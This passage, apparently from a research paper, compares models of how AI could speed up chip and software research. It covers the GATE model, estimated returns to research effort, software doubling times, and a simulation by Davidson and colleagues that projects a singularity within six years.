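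*GATE* has no separate term for artificial chip researchers. Its equation defines effort as the money invested in hardware research, whether people or AI do the work. AI speeds up hardware progress by making the economy larger, which pays for more research. Users who expect people to remain a bottleneck can reduce the exponent that corresponds to our a.

For software, Chan and colleagues derive the same acceleration condition as ours and put their equivalent of a/d between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. For two of the three, the uncertainty range includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. For chips, the ratio is about 5 when all inputs grow together. Hardware therefore has more margin against rising difficulty, but software starts from a much shorter doubling time.

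With average values from these three areas, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling in software would take 76% as long as the last. The first would take 4.5 months, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The same calculation for chips, with a first doubling of two years and no delays, gives a little over four years.

Software could also shorten the hardware doubling time directly, because better programs get more research out of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the computing needed to run an artificial chip researcher fell equally fast, the research effort from a fixed set of computers would triple every year. That continuously compounded growth rate is 16 times the rate for chip research effort between 1971 and 2014.

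Davidson and colleagues model links between research sectors, along with the economic feedback in which greater output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, and still get a singularity within six years. If they are right, chip research could speed up while people still do most of it, because the first strong feedback would be in software.
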